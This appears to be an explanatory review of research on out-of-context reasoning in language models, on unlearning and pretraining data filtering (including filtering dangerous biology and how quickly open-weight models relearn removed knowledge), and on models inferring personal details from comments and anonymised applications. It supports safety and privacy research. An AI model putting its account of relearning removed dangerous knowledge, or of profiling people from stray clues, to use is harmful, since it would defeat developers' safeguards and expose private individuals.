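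Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in the text it is working from. The reasoning can be deductive, as when a model names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born without first writing the year. It can also be inductive, as when a model infers a latent variable from many training examples that each give only a little evidence about it. The model can then use what it inferred to answer other kinds of question.

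### Identifying City 50337

In the best-known example, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one, such as a distance of about 16,900 km between City 50337 and Sydney.

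A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle. For Sydney, a distance of 16,900 km gives a circle with a radius of about 3,100 km, centred on the opposite side of the globe in the North Atlantic. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third is enough to tell which is right. Treutlein and colleagues added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the unknown one, so that no example included a nearby city.

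The experiment used ten copies of the model, each trained with different labels for the cities on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per city. When the models predicted distances to faraway cities that were not in their training examples, they were off by 283 km on average. Asked which city a label stood for, they gave the right name 56% of the time. They also gave the correct local food a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning data contained no questions about the cities' names or local foods.

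A model might learn which five cities were involved without learning which label belonged to which city. To allow for this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about the wrong label. A model that named one of the five cities at random would score 20% on this baseline, well below 56%.

### Coins, functions and parity

In one of the other tasks, the hidden fact was a biased coin's chance of heads, which the model had to work out from examples that each showed a single flip. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single example could reveal the answer. The models were not very accurate when asked for the chance of heads. But those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin, and this difference was enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly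 by coin.

In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. It could write correct definitions for most of them and could also work backwards from an output to an input. It even learned functions such as x + 883, which it had probably not seen often before. It had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition, and it was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function to the result of another.

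Parity problems showed the model only whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. For example, suppose X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. Then X3 must be 0, so X2 is 0 and X1 is 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The labels may have helped by giving the model something to associate with what it learned. In the hardest task, Treutlein and colleagues left the labels out. Each example came from one of two functions, with no name or hint that there were two. The models chose the right pair from a list more often than the baseline, but they still did poorly.

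GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave both models. However, they concluded that current models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the same examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked for an immediate answer. On the cities, coins and parity problems, the model did about as badly as the baselines, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. They think this means that the model infers the hidden fact during fine-tuning, not by recalling its training examples when questioned. The comparison favours fine-tuning, though, because they chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do and used thousands of examples for it. They did not test whether the model would do better with examples in the prompt if it could write out its reasoning.

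### The model already knew Paris

Before the experiment, GPT-3.5 had been trained on a great deal of text about Paris, probably including its distances from many other cities. It only had to connect a new label to a city covered in that training. The experiment therefore does not show that a model could reconstruct Paris if a developer had removed every mention of the city from its training data.

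Suppose a developer removed every mention of Paris from the training data but left in the distances from other cities to "City 50337", a label that stands for Paris. A model might still learn where the city was and guess that its people spoke French. It could not learn that the city was called Paris, because the remaining text would be the same if the city had another name.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how a model makes the connection. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. They compared what the add-on contributed when the model read a training example with what it contributed when the model read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions nearly always lay along the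 same line. In effect, the add-on had learned to add a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal numbers.

Wang, Engels and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly and added it only where the label appeared. This worked at least as well as LoRA on the questions about cities and functions. They suggest that the model already represents each city in a form it can use for other tasks. Pushing the label towards that representation improves the model's distance predictions and, as a result, its answers about food.

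But the learned vectors were very different from the obvious choice, the difference between the model's internal numbers for the real name and for the label. Separate training runs also produced quite different vectors. When LoRA changed every layer, the model almost never passed the tests on cities or functions, although changing one well-chosen layer worked. The inference can therefore depend on details of the training method, even when the answer is a familiar city.

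### Combining facts about invented people

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found almost no ability to infer a missing fact from entirely new ones. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the birth years of people with names such as "ReverentDawn" until it could recall at least 90% of the facts. They then asked it questions that required two facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

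| Facts given | Question | Guessing | Facts in separate training texts | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birth years of two people | Were they born in the same year? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| One person's birth year, and who shares it | When was the other person born? | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
| Two people who each share a birth year with a third | Were the two born in the same year? | 50.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

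Llama 2 could do the reasoning when the facts were in its prompt. Training it on examples of this reasoning did not help much when it had to recall the facts.

Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite, with fine-tuning working better than the prompt. Two differences between the tasks could explain this. Their task required combining thousands of noisy distances, which is harder to do in a prompt than comparing two birth years. Their task also involved Paris, which the model had already learned about, whereas ReverentDawn was new to it.

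Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the second explanation more directly. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, that a fictional Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall both facts but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately. They did much better when they could write out the steps.

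The result changed when one of the facts came from the model's original training. The researchers taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 details about fictional people, such as their favourite programming languages, then asked questions such as who created a person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any steps. It could recall about 65% of the facts about real things, so it often failed to combine two facts that it could recall separately.

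Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model which learns "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce Hay as an answer, but doesn't store the name in a form it can use to look up something else. They were surprised that the model did better when one of the facts was about a real thing, and left explaining this to future work.

Weak associations may be even less predictable. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour coastal teams. Terry expected the models' politics to diverge, but they gave similar political answers.

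Newer models are better at combining facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without writing out their reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. All these facts were in the models' training data, so the scores do not measure how well the models would combine new ones.

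Models have trouble combining facts without writing out their reasoning, but this does little to keep a removed fact hidden. If a model can recall two facts that imply a third, it can usually write them down and draw the conclusion, or a user can ask for each fact and draw it themselves.

### Models trained from scratch

One way to rule out earlier knowledge is to train a model starting from random weights. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with small models and 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as codes such as "c_1234". The training text consisted of answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. It never gave a city's coordinates.

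For most of the tasks, a linear probe could still recover the coordinates from the trained model. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main patterns in the internal numbers resembled a world map even without a probe. The model had no earlier knowledge of these places, so it must have built the map from the relations between them.

Park then fine-tuned this model on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis. Training on angles between cities let the model use the Atlantis cities in other kinds of question too, while training on distances let it use them only for distances. Training on distances together with another kind of question often gave worse results than training on the other kind alone. The combined training also left the new cities out of place on the model's internal map, and a probe's errors in locating them were nearly ten times as large.

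This seems to conflict with the City 50337 result, where distances were a large part of the training data. But Treutlein and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which already represented Paris, while Park's model had to learn representations of new cities. Treutlein and colleagues also included compass directions in the training data, and their model was far larger.

When Park included Atlantis from the start of training, a probe could locate its cities as well as any others. This setup is closer to a developer deleting a fact before training, because the remaining hints are present throughout training.

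Researchers can also miss what a model has inferred. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a model from scratch on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the street map, although 99% of its turns were legal. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) finds a highly faithful map in the same model's internal numbers.

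None of these experiments deletes a real fact from ordinary text. *Under the Influence* (2026) comes closer by comparing models trained on full text collections with models trained on the same collections without the passages that supported certain facts. Removing those passages lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts by only 3.7 points for one collection and 3.2 for Wikipedia.

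The filtered models may have inferred some answers from the remaining text, much as other words restored the circle of months after Karkada and colleagues deleted the links between the months. But the filter may also have missed some passages, and the models trained on the full data did poorly on factual questions, so accuracy had little room to fall. To show that inference was responsible, researchers would need to also remove the suspected hints and find that accuracy fell further.

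### Deleting a fact from a family tree

Developers may discover only after training that a model knows something it shouldn't. They can then try unlearning, which alters the trained model so that it no longer shows that knowledge. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, explain why removing one fact may not be enough. Suppose a model knows three facts about a fictional family:

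1. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
2. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
3. Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

If unlearning removes only the first fact, anyone can still deduce it from the other two. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also removes enough of the other facts that nobody can deduce the first one from what remains. (Real families are less tidy, since Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother, but the researchers treat the rule as always true.)

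The exact definition of deep unlearning uses the deductive closure of a set of facts, which is the smallest set that contains those facts and everything that a given list of rules implies from facts in the set. If K is the set of facts the model knows, U is the set that unlearning removes, and R is the set of rules, then the remaining facts are K \ U and their deductive closure is Ω(K \ U, R). Unlearning a fact k is deep if k is not in that closure.

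In the example, removing facts 1 and 3 is enough if the model knows nothing else about the family. But suppose it also knows that Camila has a daughter and that this daughter is Wyatt's sister. These two facts also imply fact 1, so unlearning has to remove at least one of them too. Two pairs of facts now imply the hidden fact, and there are four ways to remove one fact from each pair. The removed facts must also not be deducible from the facts that remain, so the number of necessary deletions can grow quickly.

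Wu and colleagues built a set of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing relationships. Removing a single relationship properly could mean removing more than ten facts. They taught the set to four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 relationships, one at a time. They measured two things:

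- Recall is the share of the necessary deletions that the method made. There may be several sets of deletions that would work, so they used the one that the method came closest to completing.
- Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still knew.

No method scored 0.8 on both. The best result came from gradient ascent, which reverses normal training by making the target sentence less probable. When it reached a recall of at least 0.8 in Llama 2, the model lost 23% of the facts it should have kept. Losses were greater among other family relationships than among facts such as people's jobs and birthplaces.

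Even at a recall of 0.8, the hidden fact can still be deduced, because missing any necessary deletion leaves at least one route to it. Removing only the target sentence was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it with little damage to other facts.

### Cutting the chains in larger models

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried deep unlearning on facts from the Harry Potter books that two larger models already knew. Removing the statement that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, isn't enough to hide the fact, because the model may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

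The method first queries the model about people connected to the target fact and searches the model's internal numbers for related names. It then checks which chains of facts imply the target. Finally, it chooses a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it has found. A fact has greater weight if the model is more confident of it.

The table compares three choices of what to remove. All three use an unlearning method that also trains the model on text it should keep. The first score for each model measures how much unlearning weakened the chains that imply the target facts, where 0 means no change and 1 means unlearning broke all of them. The second score is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same.

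| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

In Qwen, the minimum cut keeps most of the benefit with much less damage to the model, but in Gemma it leaves many chains partly intact. This method also gave the minimum cut its best result in Qwen, raising the chain score by 59% over removing the targets alone. With the other four methods, the gain was between 12% and 17%, and the model lost more nearby knowledge. When gradient ascent was used to remove all the supporting facts, Gemma's scores for nearby facts and general reasoning both fell to zero.

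Removing only the target fact can strengthen the chains of supporting facts that lead to it. When Wang, Niu and colleagues used LoRA to unlearn the target facts in Qwen, three of the five methods raised the model's confidence in the supporting facts.

Deep unlearning also gets harder as the number of targets grows. In Qwen, the average chain score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The researchers suggest their search missed more of the chains for the later targets. A cut can block only the chains that someone has found, and there are other ways to recover a fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of inference that unlearning would have to block, including identifying someone through an alias and ruling out every other possibility.

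Deductive closure does not cover inductive evidence like the distances to City 50337. No two or three of those noisy distances strictly imply that the city is Paris, so a developer cannot block the inference by removing a premise from a short deduction. Deleting a few hundred of the 5,045 examples would probably make little difference, because the rest still indicate the same location. To prevent the inference, a developer would have to remove most of the evidence, and might need to filter out the whole subject.

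## When does removing data keep a model ignorant?

Removing data works best when a developer removes a whole subject. Models trained without medical text have done no better than guessing on medical exam questions, and removing it set larger models back more than smaller ones. These results come from fairly small models, though, and a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt.

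### Deleting documents or deleting words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping related subjects such as biology.

The usual method is document filtering, in which a classifier scores every document and the developer deletes those that score too high. But many documents mix subjects. In one set of web pages, only about 23% contained no medical tokens, and only half the tokens in the pages that the classifier marked as medical were medical. Document filtering therefore deletes harmless text and still leaves medical sentences in the pages it keeps. Models can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

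Token filtering classifies each token separately. It uses the words on both sides because a word like "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. The table compares document filtering with two ways of filtering tokens.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Nothing from a medical document | Nothing from a medical document |
| Loss masking | The full text | Only the non-medical tokens |
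| Token removal | The text with a blank marker in place of each medical token | Only the non-medical tokens |

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each version of the text. They measured each model's loss (the average penalty per token) on medical articles, then worked out how little computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to reach the same loss.

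The slowdown from filtering is C_f / C_b, where C_f is the computation used to train a filtered model and C_b is the smaller amount with which an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss. To find C_b, the researchers plotted the unfiltered models' loss against computation on logarithmic scales and interpolated between the points. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

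The slowdowns are so large because extra computation lowers the loss slowly. If an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^−α, where C is the computation used in training, a slowdown of S means the filtered model's loss is S^α times that of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation. With α = 0.05, for example, a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a 19% higher loss, and a slowdown of 7,000 to a 56% higher loss.

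We can also translate the slowdown into model size. In this series, training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. The document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million (1.8 billion / √30). The model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measured points and is probably less exact than the 30-fold one.

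### Exams and everyday questions

Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models to answer multiple-choice questions, because a model can predict medical articles well without knowing medicine. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing and clearly worse than the unfiltered model. They matched the unfiltered model on the humanities and on sciences unrelated to medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

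A more sensitive test shows more damage to biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical filtering with models of up to 1 billion parameters and measured how much probability the models gave to correct answers. In the largest model, the damage to biology was about a third of that to medicine, with either document or token filtering. The damage to other subjects was much smaller.

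Token filtering made correct written answers to common health questions at least ten times rarer. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model replied fluently that a cold typically occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F, presumably because it had learned the word "cold" mostly from text about the weather.

The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A probe separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in these models as in the unfiltered one. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest these models learn to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than telling one branch of medicine from another.

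### Why larger models fell further behind

The slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering, even though larger models are better at inference and might be expected to infer the missing medical knowledge from the remaining text. That text still included public health, epidemiology, psychology and most of biology, which the filter did not count as medicine.

The filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but the unfiltered models improved faster. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences. The researchers removed one broad group of proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one test of predictions about the removed group, the filtered models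 gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered models did (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On other proteins, they gained 99% as much. Some ability to make predictions about the removed group therefore carried over from the remaining data.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the gap also widened for several technical subjects in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but stayed small for the subjects they kept.

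A likely reason is that filtering out a whole subject also removes most of the text that knowledge of the subject would help predict. Models learn the letters in words and the order of the months because this knowledge helps them predict their training text. Without medical articles, clues about medicine remain scattered through other documents, but combining them does little to improve a model's predictions. Medical knowledge keeps improving an unfiltered model's predictions, and a larger model can store more of it.

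The difference between loss masking and token removal fits this explanation. With masking, the model can still use medical words to predict the text around them. When Rathi and Radford later trained their largest models on medical articles, the masked model needed only about a quarter as much text as the model trained with removal to catch up with the unfiltered one.

### Filtering a dangerous subject

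In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data for larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They tested the models on a public set of questions about proxy knowledge, which is related to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless itself.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. The remaining documents, about 8% of the total, go to the second stage, where a small language model trained on labelled examples decides which to delete. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. A stricter version skips the second stage and deletes every document with two or more of the terms.

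The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 25% on proxy knowledge. In the second column, the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare the options.

| Filter | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, answers scored separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Term search only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
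| Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

When O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, filtering removed all the knowledge they could measure. In the multiple-choice format, the filtered models still scored about ten points above guessing. The models may have learned something by inference or from documents that the filter missed, but they may also have used shortcuts in the format. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original set of questions. The researchers excluded questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, but some shortcuts probably remained.

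The researchers also tried to fill the gap with false information by adding papers rewritten to include many errors to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to find shortcuts in the questions.

Filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. They lacked the facts, but filtering out one subject had not removed their general ability to read. Circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's processing of an unwanted subject, did prevent the models from using the abstracts, but further training on the subject undid this.

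### How quickly a model can relearn

Further training is a particular concern for open-weight models because anyone can download and modify them. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking on its own quickly lost its effect even when they trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The same training did not change the filtered models' proxy knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted learning the removed subject much better than the others did when trained further on papers about it, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers note that this is little training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think collecting suitable text may be harder.

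Glarou and Jaggi found much faster recovery. Their 1-billion-parameter document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model did, while the token-filtered model needed 230,000. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel and cannot replace the medical knowledge in a fifth of the training data, so much of what the model recovered was probably the style and vocabulary of medical articles.

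O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, which depend more on facts. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies. It also suggests that part of the 7,000-fold slowdown came from the models' unfamiliarity with medical writing, although their exam scores show they also lacked the facts.

Glarou and Jaggi slowed relearning by combining document filtering with gradient ascent. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made medical text less probable. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. This was still only 0.01% as much text as it was originally trained on.

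For the protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the removed group restored nearly all the lost performance with little compute. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information about a subject does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, because a model can contain no information about the subject and still learn it quickly.

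### Subjects, single facts and behaviour

Removing a whole subject from the training data also removes most of the facts a model could use to infer the missing information, whereas removing a single fact, such as one family relationship, leaves those supporting facts in place.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for removing broad areas of knowledge than for preventing narrower unwanted behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a model needs no precise knowledge to write something abusive.

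Image generators have a similar problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained without any images that a safety filter had flagged still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. A stricter filter removed another 14.7% of the training images but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. A model may be able to build an unsafe image from elements that are harmless separately. If so, a filter that judges one image at a time couldn't remove all of those elements.

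### What the remaining text gives away

Filtering has much less effect when the remaining text resembles what was removed. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories about 48 topics, leaving out a few topics at a time. They measured how much training an unfiltered model needed to predict the missing stories as well as the filtered models did. It needed 65% of its full training to do this for stories about a deadline. By contrast, an unfiltered model in the medical experiment needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation to match the largest model trained with token removal.

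The first measure follows a single training run and the second compares models of different sizes, but the contrast is too large for that difference to explain. A story about a deadline shares most of its words and plot with other stories, while medical articles contain many terms and facts that rarely appear elsewhere.

It also matters how hard the removed information is to infer. A capable model could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if a developer deleted every statement of it but kept the rest of geometry. But if a clinical trial was the only evidence that one drug works better than another, and the developer deleted every trace of the trial, the model could not recover the result by reasoning. Many medical facts depend on this kind of evidence, so medicine is a favourable case for filtering. A subject whose facts follow from general science or mathematics would be harder to hide, especially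 from a model that can reason at length.

Researchers do not yet know how often this happens in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless text that passes a filter, and how this changes with scale.

### When the filter makes mistakes

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. To see how much errors matter, they randomly flipped some of its decisions. Flipping 10% of them, for example, would raise the error rate to about 19%. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective.

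A developer can delete any text that might belong to the unwanted subject. This also removes a lot of useful text, but larger models can learn the wanted subjects from what is left. However, if the developer is removing medicine and keeping biology, a model that needs fewer examples to learn biology may also need fewer to learn medicine, so it could learn more from any medical text the filter misses.

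Incomplete labels cause a similar problem because a filter can delete only what someone has identified. Roland and colleagues compared filtering with a method that trains separate parts of a network on different subjects, so that a developer can switch off the part trained on an unwanted subject. The two methods performed about equally well when all the data was labelled, but filtering removed the unwanted abilities far less effectively when only some of it was.

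Filtering also works better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective, so a developer who filters only the later data to save effort would lose most of the benefit.

### From 1.8 billion parameters to the frontier

A model with 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards; DeepSeek-V3 is about 370 times larger. The largest models also train on far more text, so their training data contains more of the passages that a filter misses.

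Suppose 20% of the training text is medical and the filter misses 5% of that. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, Rathi and Radford's largest model would train on about 36 billion tokens, including 360 million tokens of medical text that the filter missed. With 15 trillion tokens, the same filter would miss 150 billion, more than four times as many as that model's entire training text.

But leaks of this kind also grew within the experiments, because the larger models trained on more text. The amount of text grew about 30-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models still widened. Roland and colleagues saw it widen over a 100-fold range of model sizes. It would be surprising if the trend reversed just above 5 billion parameters, but the experiments provide little evidence about models 100 times larger.

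Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. The filtered models in these studies were also too weak to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Inference is most likely to succeed with that kind of reasoning, because models combine separate facts much better when they can write out the steps.

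## Can information be kept from a model while it is being used?

A user can leave a fact out of a prompt, but a model can often work it out from what remains. This is usually easier than recovering a fact that a developer removed from the training data, because the model still has its general knowledge and only has to connect it with clues in the prompt. Researchers have found that models can infer personal details from online comments, ethnicity and gender from anonymised job applications, and that a conversation is a test from signs within it.

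### Personal details in online comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no place, but GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

The researchers collected comments that 520 Reddit users posted between 2012 and early 2016. They read the comments themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight personal details. The models received only the comments, while the researchers could also see which forum each comment came from, such as one about Houston, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases.

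GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels that the researchers were fairly sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy for each detail.

| Detail | First guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Current location | 86.2% |
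| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

GPT-4's 86.2% accuracy on location is more impressive than its 97.8% on sex, because a random guess at sex would be right about half the time, while GPT-4 had to name the location without a list of options.

The 85.5% measures GPT-4's agreement with a careful human reader, not with facts confirmed by the users, and it covers only cases where that reader could already tell. The researchers were fairly sure of only 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight details about each of 520 people. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal such details. These figures therefore don't show how much GPT-4 could infer about a typical Reddit user.

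The larger change is in speed and cost. Labelling the profiles by hand took about 112 hours, and Staab and colleagues estimate that a model does the job 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. Someone with the resources to profile only a few people by hand could profile thousands with a model.

Many of the clues are ordinary facts about a person's life. The instructions to the model in *GraphProfiler* (2026) list school and career dates, children's ages and retirement as evidence of age. A chatbot can also draw out such clues in conversation. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4 chatted with a second copy, which played a person and was told not to reveal private details. The first copy still identified the person's location in 60.3% of conversations, age in 49.6% and sex in 67.9%, though the result for sex is not far above guessing. Real people might be more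 or less careful than GPT-4 was.

### What anonymisation leaves behind

Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool from Microsoft, which replaced places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money with asterisks. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, although the tool had removed every place name it detected.

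The researchers had also rated how hard each detail was to infer, from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The table covers the five kinds of detail the tool could remove.

| Difficulty | Original comments | Anonymised comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Anonymisation worked best on details that people had stated outright. It also helped at level 4, where the clue was often a name to look up, such as that of a local event, and the tool could recognise and delete it. It helped less at level 3, where the answer depended more on reasoning. The small drop at level 5 means little, because it is a fall from 9 to 8 correct answers out of 13.

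*Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools for removing the names of people and cities are not very effective against indirect clues, such as a landmark found in only one city.

A stricter tool could remove more clues, but it would also make the text less useful. If it deleted "hook turn", nobody could tell what the commuter was complaining about. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes suppressing only the personal evidence that the user's purpose does not require. That would protect someone who mentions a hook turn while asking for a recipe, but not someone who asks how to make a hook turn.

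### Deleting sex from an application

Employers and lenders sometimes try to prevent discrimination by deleting fields such as sex or ethnicity before a program makes a decision. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this "fairness through unawareness" and explains that it fails because other features, called proxies, correlate with the deleted ones.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications applied for jobs, and the employer invited 60 of the men and 40 of the women to interviews. The employer then deletes sex from the records and trains a program to predict who was invited based on their hobbies.

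| Hobby | Men | Women | Invited in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 90 | 10 | 58% |
| Dancing | 10 | 90 | 42% |

If the program invites new applicants at these rates, it will invite 56.4% of men (0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 42) and 43.6% of women. Deleting sex from the data has reduced the gap only from 20 points to 12.8. The result is worse if the employer interviews only the 100 applicants with the highest scores. The program then picks all the footballers, 90 men and 10 women.

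Deleting hobbies too may not be enough, because weak clues add up. If five independent clues are each twice as common among women as among men, the odds that an applicant with all five is a woman are 32 to 1, or about 97%.

A single clue is sometimes enough to infer missing information. The job site Jobindex has no record of gender for people who registered a CV after September 2021. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) inferred it using a table of first names from about 600,000 people who had stated their gender. This method inferred a gender for 94.5% of people, with an F1 score of 99.25 out of 100 in those cases. The researchers needed this information to check the site for gender bias.

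### Clues in an anonymised CV

Removing the name from a CV still leaves plenty of evidence of the applicant's ethnicity and gender. To test this, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated a CV without a name for each of 100 job advertisements from Singapore. They then made 40 variants of each CV by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each added section suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, while the qualifications stayed the same.

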